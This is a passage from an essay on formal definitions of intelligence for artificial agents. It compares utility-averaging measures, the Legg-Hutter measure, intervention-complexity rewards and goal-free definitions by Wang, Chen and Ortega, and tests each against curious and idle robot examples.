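Taken literally, the average doesn't work, because it gives every agent the same score if opposite goals have equal weight. Suppose each utility function u gives a whole history a value between 0 and 1. Then 1 − u is also a utility function, and about as simple. An agent's expected values by u and by 1 − u add up to 1 in every environment, so they average 1/2 whatever the agent does. For example, the exit robot gets 1 for finding the exit and 0 for avoiding it, and the idle robot gets 0 and 1. Reversing a utility function might take a few extra bits, which would break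 the tie, but the differences in score would then depend more on the programming language than on the agents. Υ avoids this because the agent receives reward during the run, so a learner can find out which of two opposite goals it faces.

We could repair the proposal by telling the agent which utility function applies. The proposal would then resemble Goertzel's measure. We could also fix one utility function and report the score relative to it. A utility function over whole histories can express curiosity, since the value of an observation may depend on everything the agent has seen before, so we could score the curious robot on its own aim. A constant utility function would give every agent the same score.

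One reply to the post objects that people's preferences are about states of the world, which an agent can't fully observe. This is a bigger problem for an agent that has to maximise a function of those states than for a tester, who may know the state of the test world exactly. The post also suggests replacing the weights on environments with ones updated on data from our universe, so that the score would measure how powerful an agent would be here. Legg and Veness similarly say that a complicated reference machine should resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics.

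McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, tries to avoid choosing a goal by deriving the reward from the environment itself. The reward is based on intervention complexity, which depends on a resource such as program length, running time or energy. McCane would then report two numbers, how well an agent does compared with the best possible and how quickly it improves with experience. All agents face the same reward, so a constant internal reward can't raise an agent's score, and the curious robot gets credit only where exploring increases that shared reward. Someone still has to choose the resource, though, and each one gives a different reward. The measure is easy to compute when the resource is the number of actions, but generally impossible to compute when it is program length.

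### Definitions that do not start from reward

Pei Wang's definition, which did best in the survey that Chen reports, bases intelligence on how well a system adapts with limited knowledge and resources. A good attempt at an impossible task can therefore count in a system's favour, while a program that succeeds only because its builders worked out the answers in advance need not count as intelligent. Under this definition, the worm-hunting bird with the built-in policy from Sorg's thesis would forage well but adapt little.

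Wang's definition seems to suit the curious agents well. One that learns its way round a new maze with a small memory has adapted, whether or not it scores any points. But to judge whether an agent has used its resources well, we still have to know what it is trying to do. The agent that filled its memory with random pictures wasted it if the aim was to learn about the world, but not if the aim was to be surprised. The idle robot is harder to judge because it has nothing to improve. We might say that it is already perfectly adapted, or that the question of adaptation doesn't arise. Perhaps the natural standard is the agent's own goals, since those are what it uses its resources for.

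Chen's own proposal has a similar gap. He defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Prediction can be scored without reference to anyone's goals once someone has decided which events matter, but scoring benefit requires knowing who benefits. A curious agent might predict a video game very well and benefit a lot by its own standard but hardly at all by its designer's. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) tries to do without reward and argues that purposeful behaviour comes from learning compact explanations of how outcomes depend on one's own actions. That may be a good account of how agents work, but someone comparing two agents would still have to decide which outcomes to look at.

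Goertzel also has doubts about his own approach. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), he considers reward useful for describing people and animals, but suspects that a fixation on maximising it might be a feature of early minds that live with scarcity. He quotes the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, who notes that humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, and that neither seems to learn from reward. A(π, G) is hard to apply to such systems because they may have no goal G of their own. We could still measure how well the internet answers medical questions or spreads rumours, but we would be choosing those goals ourselves.
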